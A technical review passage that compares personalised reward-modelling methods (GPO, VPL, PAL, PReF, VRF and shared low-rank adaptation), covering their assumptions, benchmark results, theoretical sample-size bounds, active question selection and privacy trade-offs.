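The Persona test used statements that Anthropic had written to match various personalities. Chen and colleagues created between two and six groups of simulated users, with 10,000 in each, and gave each group one interest, such as art, mathematics or sport. Users said yes to statements that matched their interest and no to the rest. Given enough answers per user, accuracy approached 100% as K approached the true number of groups. Varying the learned space from 4 to 64 dimensions made little difference.

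Pick-a-Filter is closer to real use because it starts from people's choices between AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues took 234 users from the Pick-a-Pic dataset and assigned half of them a taste for blue tones and half a taste for red. They then tinted one image in some of the pairs. Half the time they tinted the chosen image in the user's favourite colour, and otherwise they tinted the rejected image in the colour the user disliked. The mixture ratio is the share of pairs they altered.

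At a ratio of 1, every pair contains one tinted image, so a rule based only on the user's group and the colour would always be right. PAL's 95.2% accuracy therefore shows that it can sort users by an obvious difference, but is little evidence that it can capture subtler tastes. To check that the model had not learned colour alone, Chen and colleagues also measured its accuracy on unaltered pairs. It remained above the roughly 65% they report for CLIP-H/14, the pretrained model that supplied the embeddings.

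The relabelled Reddit data came from Li and colleagues' experiments. They took the ten annotators who had judged the most summaries and replaced their choices so that a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. The best a shared model can do is predict the majority's choice on every pair. P-DPO reached 91.1%, slightly below PAL's 92.8%, although PAL's result varied by about one point between training runs.

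The conference paper reports that PAL outperforms P-DPO by 36 points on unseen users. PAL had ten comparisons from each new user and P-DPO had none, so the gap reflects the value of being able to use such data more than the quality of the two models.

### When real annotators choose

The preprint tested PAL-A on the same ten annotators' original choices. Accuracy on new pairs was 59.28% with one prototype, 59.66% with five and 59.51% with ten. The improvement from one to five is larger than the variation between runs, but it amounts to about four more correct predictions per thousand. An early version of Li and colleagues' user-embedding model reached 61.72%, but it required a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters. PAL trained 594,000 parameters on top of a frozen sentence-embedding model.

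The results for unseen users also suggest that personalisation contributed little. Chen and colleagues gave these users the average of the learned weights, without adjusting it to their own choices. PAL with five prototypes scored 59.45% for them, only 0.2 points lower than for the seen users.

On a larger version of the dataset, with more annotators, overall accuracy stayed between 61.25% and 61.45% for every K from 1 to 10. The dataset's creators had trained a shared reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 65.8%. Using a stronger shared model therefore improved accuracy far more than increasing the number of prototypes from 1 to 10.

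The flat results could mean that the annotators had similar tastes or that PAL failed to detect their differences. Results on the relabelled data give some reason to suspect that PAL-A missed differences. The two groups in that data had opposite tastes, yet PAL-A with two prototypes scored only 52.9% when it used frozen embeddings from OPT-350M, a small language model from 2022. It scored 73.0% with embeddings from DistilBERT, another small model. If the embeddings don't represent what people disagree about, adding prototypes can't help. The preprint used a third embedding model for the original labels and did not test it on the relabelled ones.

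This objection applies less to Li and colleagues' model, because they trained a large language model as well as the user embeddings. The model was only 1.1 points more accurate for seen users than for unseen users, who received the generic embedding. This small gap also suggests that there was little to gain from personalisation on this dataset, although it isn't an exact measure of what personalisation contributed, because the two groups contain different people.

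### How rubrics reduce disagreement

Chen and colleagues attribute the flat results mainly to how researchers collect preference data. Annotators often work from a rubric, a written set of criteria for choosing between responses. The rubric for Pick-a-Pic, for example, covered how attractive an image was and how well it matched the prompt. If annotators follow such instructions closely, their choices reflect how they apply the researchers' criteria and may not show personal tastes, such as a preference for muted colours or short answers.

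Selecting annotators narrows the range of tastes further. The Reddit dataset includes only annotators who agreed with its creators often enough, and a small number of people supplied most of the comparisons. For ImageReward, another reward model for images, agreement with researchers was a criterion for hiring annotators.

In the Pick-a-Pic training data, more than one user judged each of 12,487 image pairs, and they agreed on 94.4% of them, disagreeing on 701. They agreed on all 1,261 such pairs in the validation set and all 1,453 in the test set. If two people judged each of these training pairs, a perfect model shared by all users would mispredict 2.8% of their choices. The best models in Chen and colleagues' comparison mispredicted about 28% of choices in the original test set. If the repeated pairs are typical, differences in taste could explain only about a tenth of those errors.

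Annotators disagreed far more often in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined than in Pick-a-Pic or the Reddit summaries, so personalisation may help elsewhere even if it doesn't help there.

Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs with and without a rubric, so they cannot say how much disagreement the rubrics removed. People may have agreed on some pairs because one response was plainly better. Rubrics are also appropriate when developers want to train a model to a fixed standard, such as factual accuracy. But researchers can't use data collected with rubrics to learn how much users would differ if they judged responses for themselves, and Chen and colleagues call for new datasets that record those differences.

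### Accuracy with fewer trained parameters

Because Pick-a-Pic contained so little disagreement, Chen and colleagues ran PAL on it with K set to 1. All of PAL's gains on this dataset therefore come from efficiency or the form of the model, not personalisation. They compared it with PickScore, a shared reward model fine-tuned from CLIP-H/14.

| Model | Parameters trained | Accuracy on the version 1 test set | Accuracy on new pairs in version 2 |
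|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H/14 without preference training | – | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| PickScore | 986 million | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| PAL-A, K = 1 | 8.4 million | 69.3% | – |
| PAL-B, K = 1 | 6.3 million | 71.1% | 70.0% |

All the trained models in the table were trained on version 1 of the dataset. The last column leaves out the 58% of version 2 test pairs that also appear in version 1's training or validation data, because including them would inflate the scores. PAL-B was slightly less accurate than PickScore on the version 1 test set and two points more accurate on the remaining version 2 pairs. Training PAL-B on version 2 raised its score on those remaining pairs to 70.5%. The 2.5-point advantage in the paper's abstract comes from this result, but PickScore was not trained on that extra data.

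PAL-B trained 156 times fewer parameters than PickScore and used one consumer graphics card instead of eight data-centre ones. Training therefore takes much less compute, but there is less effect on the compute needed to score an image, because PAL still runs all of CLIP-H/14 to produce the embedding.

On the Reddit summaries, the PAL model with the reported accuracy of 92.8% has 352 million parameters and P-DPO has 6.7 billion. PAL therefore has about 19 times fewer, although the claim in the conference paper's abstract is 100 times fewer than the previous best method. P-DPO's parameters also generate the responses, whereas PAL only scores them and needs a separate policy to generate them. The PAL-B version that trained the fewest parameters, 2.4 million, kept the same OPT-350M model frozen and scored 79.5%, so training the language model as well added 13 points.

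The results on the relabelled summaries roughly separate PAL's gain in efficiency from its gain from personalisation. With one prototype, the 352-million-parameter PAL-B scored 60.0%, about the same as the 58.9% that Li and colleagues reported for ordinary DPO with 6.7 billion parameters. This is a gain in efficiency, since PAL-B matched a much larger shared model. Adding a second prototype raised accuracy by 33 points. That gain came from personalisation, though the researchers had created the difference between users in this data themselves.

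## What each method assumes about the population of users

Two prototypes suited the relabelled Reddit summaries because the data contained exactly two kinds of user. Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of taste a real population contains, or whether tastes fall into kinds at all. GPO, VPL and PAL each make an assumption about how people differ, and a user who doesn't fit it may get poor predictions even after supplying many examples.

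GPO assumes no fixed formula for how groups differ. Its transformer can learn any pattern in the training groups' answers, but its predictions for a new group rely only on those patterns. It therefore needs training groups that resemble future ones, and enough of them to show which patterns are common. With Alpaca, GPO scored higher on OpinionQA as the share of groups used for training rose from 40% to 80%, although the test groups also changed. Zhao and colleagues also warn that survey respondents may not represent their whole group, and that using English may affect results for non-native speakers.

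VPL needs several labelled pairs from each annotator, because it infers z from some of a person's choices and uses others to train the reward network. Its Gaussian prior doesn't require tastes to follow a bell curve, because the reward network can divide the range of z into regions, as in the example where 30% of the curve stood for people who prefer brief answers. The more restrictive assumption is that future users come from the same population as the training users. Poddar and colleagues also assume that a user's context answers represent that person accurately.

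PAL makes the strictest assumption. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues argue that people differ systematically but that subgroups share traits, for example through education or culture. They therefore describe each person as a weighted average of K prototypes, with no negative weights.

### A user unlike any in training

Suppose PAL's map f again leaves every point where it is, and the two prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate measures detail and the second measures humour. A new user wants both, so their ideal point is (1, 1). Response A, at (1, 1), is detailed and funny, while response B, at (0, 0), is neither. The squared distance from the user's ideal point is 0 to A and 2 to B, so with a logistic link the user chooses A 88% of the time.

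PAL can only place the user at (w, 1 − w), for some w between 0 and 1. The squared distances from that point are

A: (1 − w)² + w²

B: w² + (1 − w)²

These are equal, so every permitted blend predicts 50%. Other comparisons don't help PAL find a better description:

| Comparison | User's true chance of choosing the first | Prediction with equal weights | Prediction with all weight on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
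| (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 1) or (1, 0) | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| (1, 1) or (0, 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |

Moving the weights towards one prototype corrects one prediction and makes another worse. If the user supplies equal numbers of all three comparisons, PAL learns equal weights, as it would for somebody at (0, 0), who dislikes both qualities. More examples can't solve the problem, because PAL changes only the weights for a new user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users outside the range of its prototypes and suggest that future versions keep learning prototypes as new users arrive.

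PAL makes a smaller error for some users outside the range, getting the direction of their preference right but underestimating its strength. A person at (2, −1) has a more extreme version of the first prototype's taste and chooses (1, 0) over (0, 1) more than 99% of the time. The closest description PAL permits is the prototype itself, which predicts 88%.

VPL and GPO have no such boundary, but they can still fail on users whose combination of preferences was missing from training. If every VPL training user wanted either detail or humour, the reward network has had little training in scoring answers for someone who wants both. The encoder will still output a distribution over z, and it isn't trained to be less confident when a combination of choices is unfamiliar. If support for stricter gun laws went with concern about climate change in GPO's training groups, the model could mispredict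 a new group that supports stricter gun laws but worries little about climate change. The group's answers on guns would push the climate prediction in the wrong direction, though an example about climate in the context could correct this.

### Small minorities

GPO picks its training groups with equal probability, so a group that makes up 2% of the population influences the transformer as much as one that makes up half. Developers still have to define each group and survey enough of its members. With 50 respondents, an estimate of the share of members who choose an answer would typically be off by about 7 percentage points if the share is near 50%. Members who disagree with the rest of their group affect GPO only through these group-wide shares.

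VPL and PAL minimise an average loss over users' choices, so rare tastes have little influence on training. Knowing every user's type reduces the average loss by 0.28 per choice in the 70/30 population, but would reduce it by only 0.04 if the minority were 3% of users. Learning to recognise minority users would therefore lower VPL's loss by much less. Its encoder should also need more evidence to identify them. In the exact calculation, choosing the brief option once would raise the probability that a user belongs to the minority to only 19%, compared with 76% in the 70/30 population.

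With PAL, a small minority may not get a prototype. Suppose an extra prototype raises held-out accuracy from 12% to 88% for 1% of users. Overall accuracy rises by about 0.8 points, which is close to the variation between training runs on the relabelled Reddit data. A developer choosing the number of prototypes, K, could easily mistake the improvement for noise and leave the extra one out.

### Tastes that change with the topic

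A person may want brief answers about cooking and detailed ones about medicine. In PAL-A, the prompt shifts a response's representation in the same way for every user. In PAL-B, the preferred direction changes with the prompt, but the user's weights don't. Suppose there are two prototypes, one that always favours brief answers and one that always favours detailed ones. Any weights that correctly predict this person's preference about cooking will then give the wrong prediction about medicine, and equal weights predict indifference on both topics. Adding a prototype with the mixed pattern would fit this person, but if users choose independently between the two styles on each of ten topics, there are 1,024 possible patterns.

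VPL's z also stays the same across topics, but its reward network receives the prompt, so a region of z could represent "brief on cooking, detailed on medicine" if some training users had that taste. If none did, the evidence from the two topics may cancel out. In the exact two-type calculation, ten brief choices about cooking and ten detailed ones about medicine leave the estimate at 30%, the same as if the person had made no choices.

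GPO suits this case better because each prediction can draw mainly on the most relevant context examples. It may still need examples on the topic being predicted, since Zhao and colleagues' tests on individuals never used examples from one topic to make predictions about another.

All three methods have trouble when a user's preferences change over time, because they ignore the order of the context examples. A choice from last year counts as much as one from yesterday unless developers remove it.

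### How many comparisons PAL needs in theory

Chen and colleagues' claim that each user needs on the order of K comparisons comes from two theorems about PAL-A with a linear map. The first covers new pairs for seen users. It limits the excess loss, which is how much worse the learned model does than the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√( (D² + KD + KN) / (Nm) )

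Here D is the length of an embedding, N is the number of seen users and m is the number of comparisons from each. The numerator is roughly the number of parameters PAL must learn. There are D² for the map, KD for the prototypes and KN for the users' weights. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. Once N is at least of the order of D², the limit shrinks to √(K/m), so each user needs on the order of K comparisons. An earlier result for separate ideal points, with no prototypes, required on the order of D comparisons per user.

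That condition on N means the low per-user figure applies only when there are very many users. With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, D² is a million, so with the 234 users in Pick-a-Filter, D²/N would be about 4,300. Learning the map would then require far more comparisons per user than learning the weights. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so PAL may need much less data in practice.

The second theorem covers unseen users. Its limit on the excess loss is

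√( (D² + DK²) / N ) + √( K / m )

In the second term of this formula, m is the number of comparisons from the new user. The first term reflects errors in the map and prototypes and falls only as the number of seen users grows, so more comparisons from new users cannot make up for a training set with too few people.

Both theorems assume that each comparison uses two responses whose embeddings are drawn independently and uniformly from the surface of a sphere. Real embeddings don't fit this assumption because they cluster by topic, and two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. The second theorem also assumes that new users come from the same population as the seen ones. Its guarantee is an average over that population, so predictions for a small group can be much worse.

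The theorems compare PAL with the best possible blend. For the user at (1, 1), more comparisons bring PAL's predictions closer to the best blend's, which are still 50%. The theorems therefore guarantee that PAL can learn a user's weights efficiently, but not that any weights describe the user well.

### Sharing part of a larger adjustment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, a paper from the AISTATS conference, allow users to differ in many more ways. They start with an existing reward model and give user i a low-rank adjustment to its parameters:

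Θᵢ = Θ₀ + B Wᵢ

All users share the matrix B, which sets k directions in which the parameters can move. Each user has a separate matrix Wᵢ, which determines how the parameters move along those directions. The reward doesn't have to be a distance or a weighted sum of shared features.

For a d₁ × d₂ parameter matrix, the data needed per user grows with the quantities below. The last column uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, k = 8 and N = 1,000 users.

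| Method | Parameters to learn per user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the whole matrix for each user | d₁d₂ | 16.8 million |
| Separate low-rank adjustments | k(d₁ + d₂) | 65,536 |
| Low-rank adjustments with a shared B | k(d₁/N + d₂) | about 32,800 |

These figures show how the requirements scale and are not literal numbers of comparisons. Most of the reduction comes from using low-rank adjustments. For a square matrix, sharing B at most halves the remaining requirement, because each user still needs a separate Wᵢ. PAL with two prototypes has only one free number per user, so the extra flexibility requires considerably more data.

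The main theorem bounds how far each user's trained policy falls short of a target policy, measured by that user's true reward. One term in the bound shrinks with more data, and another depends on how much of the variation between users lies outside the k shared directions. The bound for an individual user also has a term for the distance between their true adjustment and the best shared approximation. More comparisons from an unusual user don't remove this term. The last two terms disappear only if everyone's true adjustment fits the k directions exactly.

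The proof requires the reward to change smoothly with its parameters and the sample to be large enough to reflect real differences between reward functions. It also requires some version of the model to describe each person's choices correctly. Developers can't check directly how well people fit the k directions, because they never observe anyone's true parameters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that similar users benefit more from sharing. But their error bound becomes useless if users' adjustments span fewer than k directions, because the data then can't determine all of B. Users therefore need to vary enough to reveal the shared directions, but not vary much outside them.

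The experiments used the five labellers who had supplied the most comparisons in the Reddit summary dataset. Accuracy was 74.65% with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method, and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 66.13%. These are small gains, and a test on five people can't show how well the method would work for a varied population.

### When user diversity helps

In the May preprint *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how varied users must be for a shared model to learn from them efficiently. The theory treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of hidden features that all users share, with weights specific to that user.

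If training users all have the same priorities, a model can fit their choices and still mispredict a new user's. Suppose every training user values detail and humour equally, with weights of (1, 1) or (2, 2). Response P has features (1, 0) and response Q has features (0, 1), so these users like them equally. A model that wrongly gives both responses the features (0.5, 0.5) fits all their choices. A new user who cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), would choose P 73% of the time, but the model predicts 50% whatever weights it learns for that user. Training users with different priorities would have revealed the error.

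In Kang's theory, a simple learner that refits after every choice and favours high-scoring answers has bounded regret if its users are varied enough. Regret is the reward users lose because the model's top answer isn't their true favourite, and "bounded" means that the total never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Users are varied enough if their weights together span every direction in the feature space. The exact condition is less strict and covers only errors in the features that could change which answer is best for some user. Kang proves that when this condition fails, total regret for a broad class of learners must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

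The theorems require a finite set of users who all keep supplying choices, so they don't cover the new user in the example. They also require the best answer to beat the second best by at least a fixed margin for essentially every user and prompt. This may not hold for language models, which can write near-copies of the same answer that would have almost equal rewards. Kang defends the margin as a reasonable way to ignore differences that people can't perceive.

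The claim that diversity is necessary seems weaker than it first appears, because Kang's other requirements appear to rule out a failure of diversity. Kang requires a closed and bounded set of candidate models, scores that vary continuously, and the same minimum margin in every candidate. If two candidates had nearly the same user weights and differed in ways users could barely detect, their scores would be nearly equal for every response, and the margin would then force them to recommend the same answer. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance relies on the same requirements and does not list diversity as a condition. Diversity can still affect the size of the fixed limit, which becomes very large when users' choices barely distinguish a good model from a bad one.

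Kang tested the theory only in simulation. In the main test, ten users supplied 400,000 comparisons in each of three runs. Errors became rare early, but the last one came after about 103,000 comparisons in one run and 380,000 in another. Even 103,000 comparisons is an average of more than 10,000 per user, so bounded regret doesn't imply that a few examples are enough.

### Choices or stated demographics

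Kang distinguishes diversity of preferences, which matters here, from general demographic diversity. A panel balanced by age, sex and region could still include nobody who likes both detail and humour.

Demographic labels can also misdescribe individuals. A system that assumed every college graduate held the group's most common view on climate change would be wrong about more than half of them. Adding written descriptions of groups lowered GPO's scores even when it was predicting the preferences of whole groups.

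Learning from people's choices avoids assigning them a view because of their age or religion, but it can still stereotype them, because all three methods assume that someone who shares a few choices with earlier users will share others. Further choices can correct a wrong guess, unless the model can't represent that person's preferences.

Users don't have to disclose personal characteristics to a system that learns from their choices, but their choices can still reveal them. If answers about guns help to predict answers about climate, they may also help someone guess a user's politics. In VPL, the vector z inferred from a user's choices could reflect a characteristic the user never disclosed. Users can't check z the way they can check a stated age or country, because it consists of hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

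The methods also differ in what developers have to store about each user. With GPO, they must keep the context examples, or the examples' embeddings and scores, because each new prediction uses them. With VPL, they can discard the examples after calculating the distribution over z, and with PAL, they can discard them after fitting the weights. PAL keeps the least information about each person, although a weight could still reveal that someone belongs to a group if one prototype mainly describes members of that group.

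Both approaches can reproduce harmful preferences. Zhao and colleagues warn that GPO's outputs may reflect biased or offensive views in its data, and that people could use responses tailored to a group to persuade its members to act unethically.

Unequal performance is harder to find without demographic data. A developer who doesn't know users' ages, for example, can't check whether predictions are worse for older people. The developer could ask volunteers for demographic information and use it only for testing, which would be in line with Wu and Bodhwani's view of demographic labels.

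## How many examples a new user must give, and which ones

A personalised reward model can't adapt to a new user until it has some of that user's judgements, and few people will answer a long questionnaire first. GPO, VPL and PAL therefore aim to need only a few examples from each new user. They usually rely on much more data from the users or groups in the training set.

| Test | Labels from each new user or group | Labels from each training user or group |
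|---|---|---|
| GPO, US groups | 15 or 20 | Answers to 500 questions |
| GPO, individuals | 12 | 30 |
| VPL, two simulated users (UF-P-2) | Up to 8 | About 4,000 |
| VPL, four simulated users (UF-P-4) | 2 to 8 | About 7,500 |
| PAL, relabelled Reddit summaries | 10 to 100 | About 2,100 on average |
| PAL, Persona statements | 1 to 1,000 | 75 to 1,000 |

The VPL figures are large partly because of how Poddar and colleagues simulated their users. One simulated user with thousands of labels is equivalent to hundreds of people with identical tastes who each label a few pairs.

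A GPO label for a group takes much more work to collect than a VPL or PAL label. If 1,000 people answer each survey question, ten questions require 10,000 individual answers.

### Accuracy as examples accumulate

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of context examples for one country, Nigeria, using Llama 2 13B. GPO needed fewer than ten examples to improve its alignment score. Pasting the examples into a prompt also helped at first, but the gains levelled off and the results varied more between runs. A separate model or reward model fine-tuned on Nigeria's answers improved slowly with more examples. Like GPO's other tests, this one didn't compare GPO with a pooled average, so it can't show how many examples GPO needs to beat that average.

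Chen and colleagues tested PAL on 31 Reddit annotators who were not in its training data. They relabelled the annotators' choices so that about 70% of the annotators always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of PAL that use the language model OPT-350M.

| Version of PAL | Seen users | New users, 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
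|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| PAL-B, language model frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| PAL-A, language model also trained | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% |

With ten labels from each new user, the best version was within about one percentage point of its accuracy on users seen in training, and more labels hardly helped. This is an easy case, because a single choice between summaries of different lengths can in principle identify a user's taste.

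PAL-A did much worse on new users than on seen ones, and 100 labels didn't close the gap. Always predicting the longer summary would score about 70% if every new user contributed equally to the test, so PAL-A gained little from the new users' labels. Chen and colleagues don't explain the failure. PAL-A is the version their sample-size theorems cover, although they assume a simpler, linear map.

### Why more prototypes need more labels

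In the Persona test, Chen and colleagues varied the number of prototypes and the number of labels from each new user. With one prototype, extra labels made no difference because there were no weights to learn. With two, accuracy rose with more labels and then levelled off. More prototypes required more labels because PAL had to learn more weights for each user.

Suppose every user is interested in either art or literature, and says yes only to statements about that interest. Their answer to one statement about art is enough to identify their interest. If the possible interests also include mathematics and music, a "no" to the art statement leaves three possibilities. If all four interests are equally common, asking about art, literature and mathematics in turn, and stopping at the first "yes", takes 2.25 questions on average.

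Users who are blends of prototypes must give still more labels, even when there are only two prototypes. In the earlier PAL-A example, a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 chose response A over response B 73% of the time. A user with equal weights would choose A 50% of the time. These users are hard to tell apart from ten choices on such pairs, because the typical error in estimating a rate near 50% is 16 percentage points. Forty choices would reduce the error to 8 points. In simulations where users were blends of five prototypes, PAL needed about 40 labels from each new user to perform about as well as it did on users seen in training.

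A model with many prototypes may describe people better once it has enough labels, but one with fewer prototypes may predict better after the first five. A developer choosing the number of prototypes therefore has to consider how many questions new users will answer.

### Questions that reveal nothing

The number of labels matters less if most of them are uninformative. If everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, a user's choice between the two reveals nothing about that user's tastes.

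Poddar and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to put objects where the user wanted them. Some users sorted objects by material and others by function, but both groups put certain objects in the same place. Answers about those objects left VPL's estimate of the user uncertain. Accuracy improved with more questions because a longer list was more likely to include an object on which users differed.

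The same problem could be serious for chatbot responses. The two simulated users in UF-P-2 made opposite choices on only about 6% of the original UltraFeedback pairs. Eight of those original pairs drawn at random would therefore include none on which the users disagreed about 60% of the time. A random sample would need 47 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

VPL's tests mostly avoided this problem. Poddar and colleagues removed from UF-P-2 the pairs on which users agreed. In Pets, they used only comparisons between dogs and cats as context, the only kind of comparison on which users differed. VPL reached perfect accuracy on Pets with one to four of these examples, but it might need more if they were chosen at random.

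### Choosing the questions in advance

Instead of asking more questions, developers can ask better ones. VPL's version of active learning, in which a model helps to choose its own data, looks for questions whose answers carry the most information about the user's hidden vector z. For one question with answer y, the mutual information is

I(z; y) = H(y) − E over z of [ H(y | z) ]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before anything is known about the user. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if z were known. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the user.

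In the population where 70% of users prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, a new user's choice between the two has an entropy of 0.93 bits. If we already knew the user's type, the entropy would still be 0.53 bits, because people sometimes choose against their usual taste. One choice therefore provides about 0.40 bits of information about the user's type, nearly half of the 0.88 bits needed to identify it fully.

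Now suppose the two responses are almost identical and everyone chooses at random. The uncertainty about the answer is at its maximum of one bit, but it would be just as high if the user's type were known, so the mutual information between the answer and the type is zero. Picking the questions whose answers are hardest to predict can therefore waste a user's time.

VPL applies the formula to a whole set of questions at once:

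maximise I(z; y₁, …, y_N) over the possible sets of N pairs

Scoring the set as a whole avoids redundant questions. Two questions about length may each be informative, but once a user has answered one, a question about humour would add more than the other. The program draws many random sets of two to eight questions, runs every possible pattern of answers (256 for eight questions) through the encoder, and keeps the set with the highest score.

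To simplify the calculation, Poddar and colleagues assume that all answer patterns are equally likely. This could overrate a question on which nearly everyone agrees, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one.

Poddar and colleagues compared chosen questions with random ones in simulated control tasks, in which an agent has to act according to a user's preferences, for example by moving to the user's preferred location. In their main text, they report that chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with half as many questions. The reduction is larger in an appendix, where about two chosen questions performed comparably to about eight random ones. They suggest that the method could transfer to language models, but they didn't test it there.

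The selection happens once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions. This questionnaire takes little compute to run, but it can't adapt when a user's first answer makes the second question redundant.

### Writing the next question for each user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced PReF, which adapts each question to the user's earlier answers. PReF describes user i's reward as a weighted sum of J base reward functions shared by all users:

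rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λᵢ_J φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Each φ scores the response in a different way, and each λ measures how much that score matters to the user. Unlike PAL's weights, the λ values can be negative and don't have to add up to one. PReF can therefore describe the user from the previous section who wanted both detail and humour. With one base function for each quality and weights of (1, 1), it correctly predicts that the user chooses an answer with both qualities over one with neither 88% of the time.

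PReF learns the base functions from a table of judgements, with a row for each training user and a column for each pair of responses. Most cells are empty. Training the user weights and base functions together from random starting values gave unstable results, so Shenfeld and colleagues start with a standard matrix factorisation of the table, then refine the result by maximum likelihood with a penalty on large user weights. The method assumes that several users judge each prompt, which is a stricter requirement than labelling every judgement with a user's identity.

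For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. To choose the next question, it looks for the pair whose reward gap could change most given what is still unknown about the weights. It measures this uncertainty, up to a factor that is the same for every pair, as

√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The vector d contains the differences between the two responses' base scores. The sum in H runs over the questions the user has already answered, p is the probability the current model assigns to one of the two answers, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

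Suppose β is 1 and a user has answered four questions about pairs that differ by one unit in detail but are equal in humour. The user chose the more detailed answer twice, so p is 0.5 and the four questions each add 0.25 to the entry for detail in H, raising it from 1 to 2. The entry for humour is still 1. The uncertainty is 0.71 for another question about detail and 1 for a question about humour, so PReF asks about humour next.

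The p(1 − p) factor gives less weight to questions with predictable answers. A question whose answer the model predicts with 95% probability adds about a fifth as much to H as one with even odds.

PReF can also write new questions, so it doesn't need a fixed pool. It finds the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain, then has a language model generate two responses that differ as much as possible in that direction. The method depends on the language model producing responses with the intended base scores.

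Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a new user's weights. In tests with users simulated by language models, the personalised reward model beat a standard one after five answers. In a test with real people, PReF's responses beat GPT-4o's default answers in 67% of comparisons. This result supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing questions well rather than from personalising at all.

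### When users give misleading answers

People sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button. To test the effect of such mistakes, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the context labels given to a trained VPL model. VPL still beat the shared BTL model and DPL with 25% of the labels reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information about the user, and VPL performed about the same as the shared model.

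Longer contexts made VPL more accurate even when many labels were reversed. To see why, suppose there are two types of user whose true answers are always opposite, and each answer has a 25% chance of being reversed. Guessing a user's type from the majority of their answers, and choosing at random when there is a tie, is right 75% of the time with two answers and 93% with eight. When people answer carelessly, a short questionnaire is therefore riskier than a long one, even if its questions are well chosen.

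Random reversals are easier to handle than consistent mistakes. Someone who answers in a hurry might always choose the shorter response because it is quicker to read. Extra questions would only make the model more confident that this person likes brief answers.

Another approach is to weight each example differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) proposes VRF, which turns each labelled pair into its own Gaussian estimate of the user's tastes. It then averages the estimates, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. If one pair gives an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the first counts four times as much and the combined estimate is 0.6. The encoder can learn to give uninformative pairs a large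 σ, so they have little effect.

VRF compares the user's combined estimate with K learned reference distributions and gives the nearest ones more weight. It then uses these weights to combine K shared reward functions, much as PReF does. Adding a new user takes a single pass through the encoder, with no separate fit.

Lee and colleagues criticise earlier factorisation methods, including PReF, for representing each user's weights as a single point with no measure of uncertainty. PReF does estimate uncertainty when it chooses questions, but doesn't use it when it scores responses. VRF's own measure is also incomplete, because its formula ignores conflict between pairs. In the example above, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is 0.45, and it would still be 0.45 if the two pairs had agreed. Conflicting pairs can still affect later predictions by spreading the user's weight over several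 reward functions. When those functions disagree about a pair, VRF moves its predicted choice rate closer to 50%.

### Learning from ordinary conversation

VPL's language experiments assume that new users will answer questions from a fixed survey. Developers can test these questions beforehand and remove the uninformative ones. But users have to answer them before they see any benefit, and their choices between prepared responses may not match what they want when they have a real problem.

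Using ordinary conversations would spare users the extra work, but they provide less suitable data. An assistant usually shows one response at a time, so there is no comparison to record unless it offers two. Users also choose the topics, and they have no reason to pick ones that reveal how their tastes differ from other people's.

A model may also have few conversations to learn from. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models, have only 5.7 conversations on average. VRF was more accurate than VPL, PAL and PReF on PRISM and two other datasets, but PRISM's participants were giving feedback for a study, which differs from everyday use.

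Whether six conversations are enough depends heavily on how often people disagree. Suppose each conversation produces one comparison. If users disagree on only 6% of comparisons, as in UltraFeedback, about a third of people with six conversations would have made at least one informative choice. If they disagree on 39%, as annotators did in MultiPref, about 95% would have. The 95% estimate is probably too high, because some of the disagreement in MultiPref came from ambiguous prompts and mistakes, which reveal little about a person's lasting tastes.

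## From a personalised reward to personalised responses

A personalised reward model only scores responses. To produce better answers, a developer can use the scores to choose among an ordinary language model's responses, or to train a model to write responses that score well.

| Method | Policy training | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | Write n − 1 more responses and score all n |
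| Reward-guided decoding | None | Score several possible continuations at each step |
| One policy per user | A separate run for each user | None |
| One policy conditioned on the user | One larger run for everybody | Very little once the system has inferred the user's tastes |

### Choosing among finished responses

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them for the current user, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. VPL and PAL rewards work with this method unmodified, and so does GPO if it has learned to predict ratings of single responses.

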